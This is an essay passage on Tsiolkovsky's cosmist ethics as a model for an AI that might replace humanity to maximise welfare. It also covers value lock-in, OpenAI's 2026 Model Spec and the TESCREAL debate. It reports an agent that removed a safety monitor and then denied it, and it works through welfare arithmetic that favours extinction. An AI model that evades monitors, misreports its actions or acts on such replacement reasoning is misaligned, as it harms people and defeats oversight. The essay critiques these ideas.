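| Patience with nursery planets | Lasts while the planet looks promising | Humanity can continue |
| Admission of possible error | Lasts until the agent is confident enough | The agent must avoid steps that nobody could reverse |

Tsiolkovsky treats two of these, free speech and patience with nursery planets, as means to an end. He defends free speech by predicting that people will disagree and make many mistakes at first, but that truth will win because it is stronger than anything else. People will then see that the best social order is rule by the best people. An agent that thought it already knew the best order would not need the debate. By his own account, Tsiolkovsky's patience with nursery planets ends if the perfect foresee only suffering there.

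Only the last two limits could save the human race if they were binding, and the admission of error is more promising because it does not depend on our being useful to anyone. The admission also follows from his own account of knowledge. In the same 1928 passage, he divides the sciences into exact and doubtful, and puts philosophy and religion among the doubtful. He says thinkers in these fields contradict one another and may all be wrong. His ethics surely belongs there too, although he hoped to derive it from the exact sciences.

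Even an agent that values doubt only as a means has a good reason to wait. Suppose the plan has a probability *p* of achieving nothing, perhaps because the successors would feel nothing, and one more generation of research would reveal this in time to fix it. In the example, a generation's delay loses about one perfect life in 1,000, so waiting is better whenever *p* is more than about 1/1,000. Bostrom argued similarly in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that safety matters far more than speed in space settlement. But this reason to wait disappears once the agent is 99.9% sure the plan would work, and it is weaker for an agent that cares only about suffering, since every generation of delay adds more suffering.

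Tsiolkovsky's humility also has a worrying exception. In 1928 he grants that beings with better minds than his may exist, but says that they do not come to our aid, and that when they do, "we will listen to them". Until then, he says, we have only the most gifted humans to guide us. Someone who took this advice today might hand moral decisions to an AI system simply because it was cleverer than we are, which would be a mistake if intelligence doesn't guarantee good values.

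### Values that nobody can change

An agent that lasted as long as Tsiolkovsky's civilisations could fix its values permanently. He describes something like this in *Scientific Ethics*, where the good is "only maintained" on the perfect worlds and the inhabitants carefully correct every deviation towards evil by leaving the deviant without offspring. If its idea of evil were mistaken, such a society would remove its dissidents along with its criminals, since both would look like deviations.

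William MacAskill argues in "Persistent Path-Dependence" (2025) that advanced AI could make such permanence possible for the first time. Past tyrants died and their successors changed course, but AI systems could enforce the same rules indefinitely. He also points out that people may soon design new kinds of beings and choose what those beings want. If an agent carrying out Tsiolkovsky's plan designs successors who approve of having replaced us, their approval is no evidence that the agent was right.

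Values could also become fixed without anyone planning it. In "The Lock-in Hypothesis" (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which language models learn people's opinions and repeat them back, making people more confident in them. They simulated this loop and also found, in records of real ChatGPT conversations, that the variety of ideas fell after new versions of the model came out. These results are suggestive, but they are far from showing that a civilisation's values could become fixed for ever.

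Tsiolkovsky's wish for new blood from the nursery planets shows that he saw part of the danger. It is sensible to leave some societies alone for this reason, because an independent society might discover something everyone else has missed. The existing rulers still decide which planets to spare and what to accept from them, so a nursery planet could supply better inhabitants but could not easily correct the rulers' values.

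### What OpenAI asks of its models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values. OpenAI puts first being faithful to what people intend. The other four are minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care.

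Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines "harm minimization" as keeping within firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. This is much more modest than Tsiolkovsky's aim, though the term might sound like his. A model that follows it tries not to do damage while it works, but has no instruction to reduce all the harm in the world. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and eliminating people would end that ability.

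*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that contrasts most sharply with Tsiolkovsky. It warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, or what future society should choose. Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings do both. They know that a lizard's or a person's true interests are those of its atoms, and they act on this without asking. Under the new Spec, a model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

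According to Mowshowitz, the Spec also requires a model to support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and to tell them when it disagrees. The model must not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. This rule would count against an agent that was forbidden to end humanity and tried to do so by lowering the birth rate.

OpenAI had explained its reasons for this in March, when it wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI argued that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everybody. It also wanted people to be able to read, criticise and revise the rules, a chance that Tsiolkovsky's perfect beings don't offer their subjects on other planets.

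However, the Spec only states what OpenAI intends. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. She adds that a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI dropped a section telling the model to love humanity, and he doesn't accept that the change was only stylistic. His worry is fair here, since an agent that loved humanity would have a reason to keep us even if something happier could replace us.

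Obedience to humans also helps only if the humans have better values than Tsiolkovsky's. If the people in charge shared his views, only the firm boundaries that OpenAI writes could stop a faithful model from acting on them. Animals are in an even weaker position because they cannot give instructions or complain.

### Cosmism and the builders of AI

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Gebru and the philosopher Torres ask why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. They trace much of the motivation to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, introduces their argument.

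"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL distinguishes two waves of eugenics, beginning with Francis Galton's, and links the tradition to AGI through transhumanism, the belief that we should use technology to enhance humans. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should put safety first and build systems with well-defined, limited purposes.

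The summary specifies "(modern) Cosmism", which differs from Tsiolkovsky's. Its main text is *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who took the name from the Russians. He shares some of Tsiolkovsky's ambition, hoping that people will merge with technology, upload their minds to computers and spread through the universe. But Goertzel's basic values are joy, growth and choice, and Tsiolkovsky's programme gives no choice to the beings it replaces. Goertzel also expects minds to survive in computers, while Tsiolkovsky expected only atoms to survive.

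Hugo de Garis had used the word differently in *The Artilect War* (2005). His "Cosmists" want to build godlike machines even if they might wipe out humanity. This is closer to Tsiolkovsky's willingness to see humanity give way to something better, although he did not think its successor would be a machine.

Tsiolkovsky gives little support to the historical part of Gebru and Torres's argument, because he was not part of the Anglo-American tradition and nobody has shown that his ethics reached the people who now build AI. He is better evidence that the combination they describe can arise independently. He was a deaf schoolteacher in Kaluga who combined selective breeding, settlement of the universe and a promised end to suffering before there were electronic computers.

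Critics think the acronym TESCREAL lumps together people who have little in common. In 2023, when Torres was already using the term, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh compared the approach to a conspiracy theory and pointed out that transhumanism also has a left-wing tradition. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, calls the beliefs loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. It covers both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who are campaigning to stop it. Globaia, in a note presenting the paper's definitions to a general audience, says that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes all of the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

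The criticism is fair as a warning against guilt by association. Knowing that someone is a longtermist does not tell you whether they would accept the replacement of humanity. Some people do accept it, such as Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argued in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that we should prepare for AI to succeed us and not resist it. Torres has distinguished the disappearance of our species from its disappearance without successors. Tsiolkovsky wanted our species to disappear, but not without successors. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) discusses whether our extinction would be so bad.

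### Are his premises to blame?

A defender of welfare-maximising ethics could blame all this on Tsiolkovsky's bad metaphysics and biology rather than on the aim of making the world as happy as possible. He believed that nobody really dies, that imperfect creatures cannot improve fast enough, and that he could tell which lives were worth living. An agent without these beliefs would count a death as the loss of a good future and would prefer curing people to replacing them.

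There is a lot of truth in this, but the example shows that correcting these beliefs isn't enough. Suppose the agent just adds up happiness minus suffering and has no opinion about atoms. Improving humans and animals and sharing the Earth gives about 12.6 million billion units. Letting present life die out and bringing in successors gives about 20 million billion, because the successors make better use of the space.

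The defender could give extra weight to the people who already exist. Each of the 10 billion humans would need to count for about 2,050 more units, or roughly 20 perfect lives, for the agent to lose more value than it gained by killing them. Many people would accept that weight. But for the agent to let humanity continue, each person's wish for descendants would have to count for about 740,000 units, or 7,400 perfect lives, and this number grows with the length of the future. To protect the wish however large the total on the other side, the defender has to treat it as a right that the agent may not trade away.

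A less demanding solution is to have the agent care less about each additional perfect life as their number grows. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an agent like this could leave the Earth to us, give the successors the rest of the light, and still achieve almost as much of its goal.
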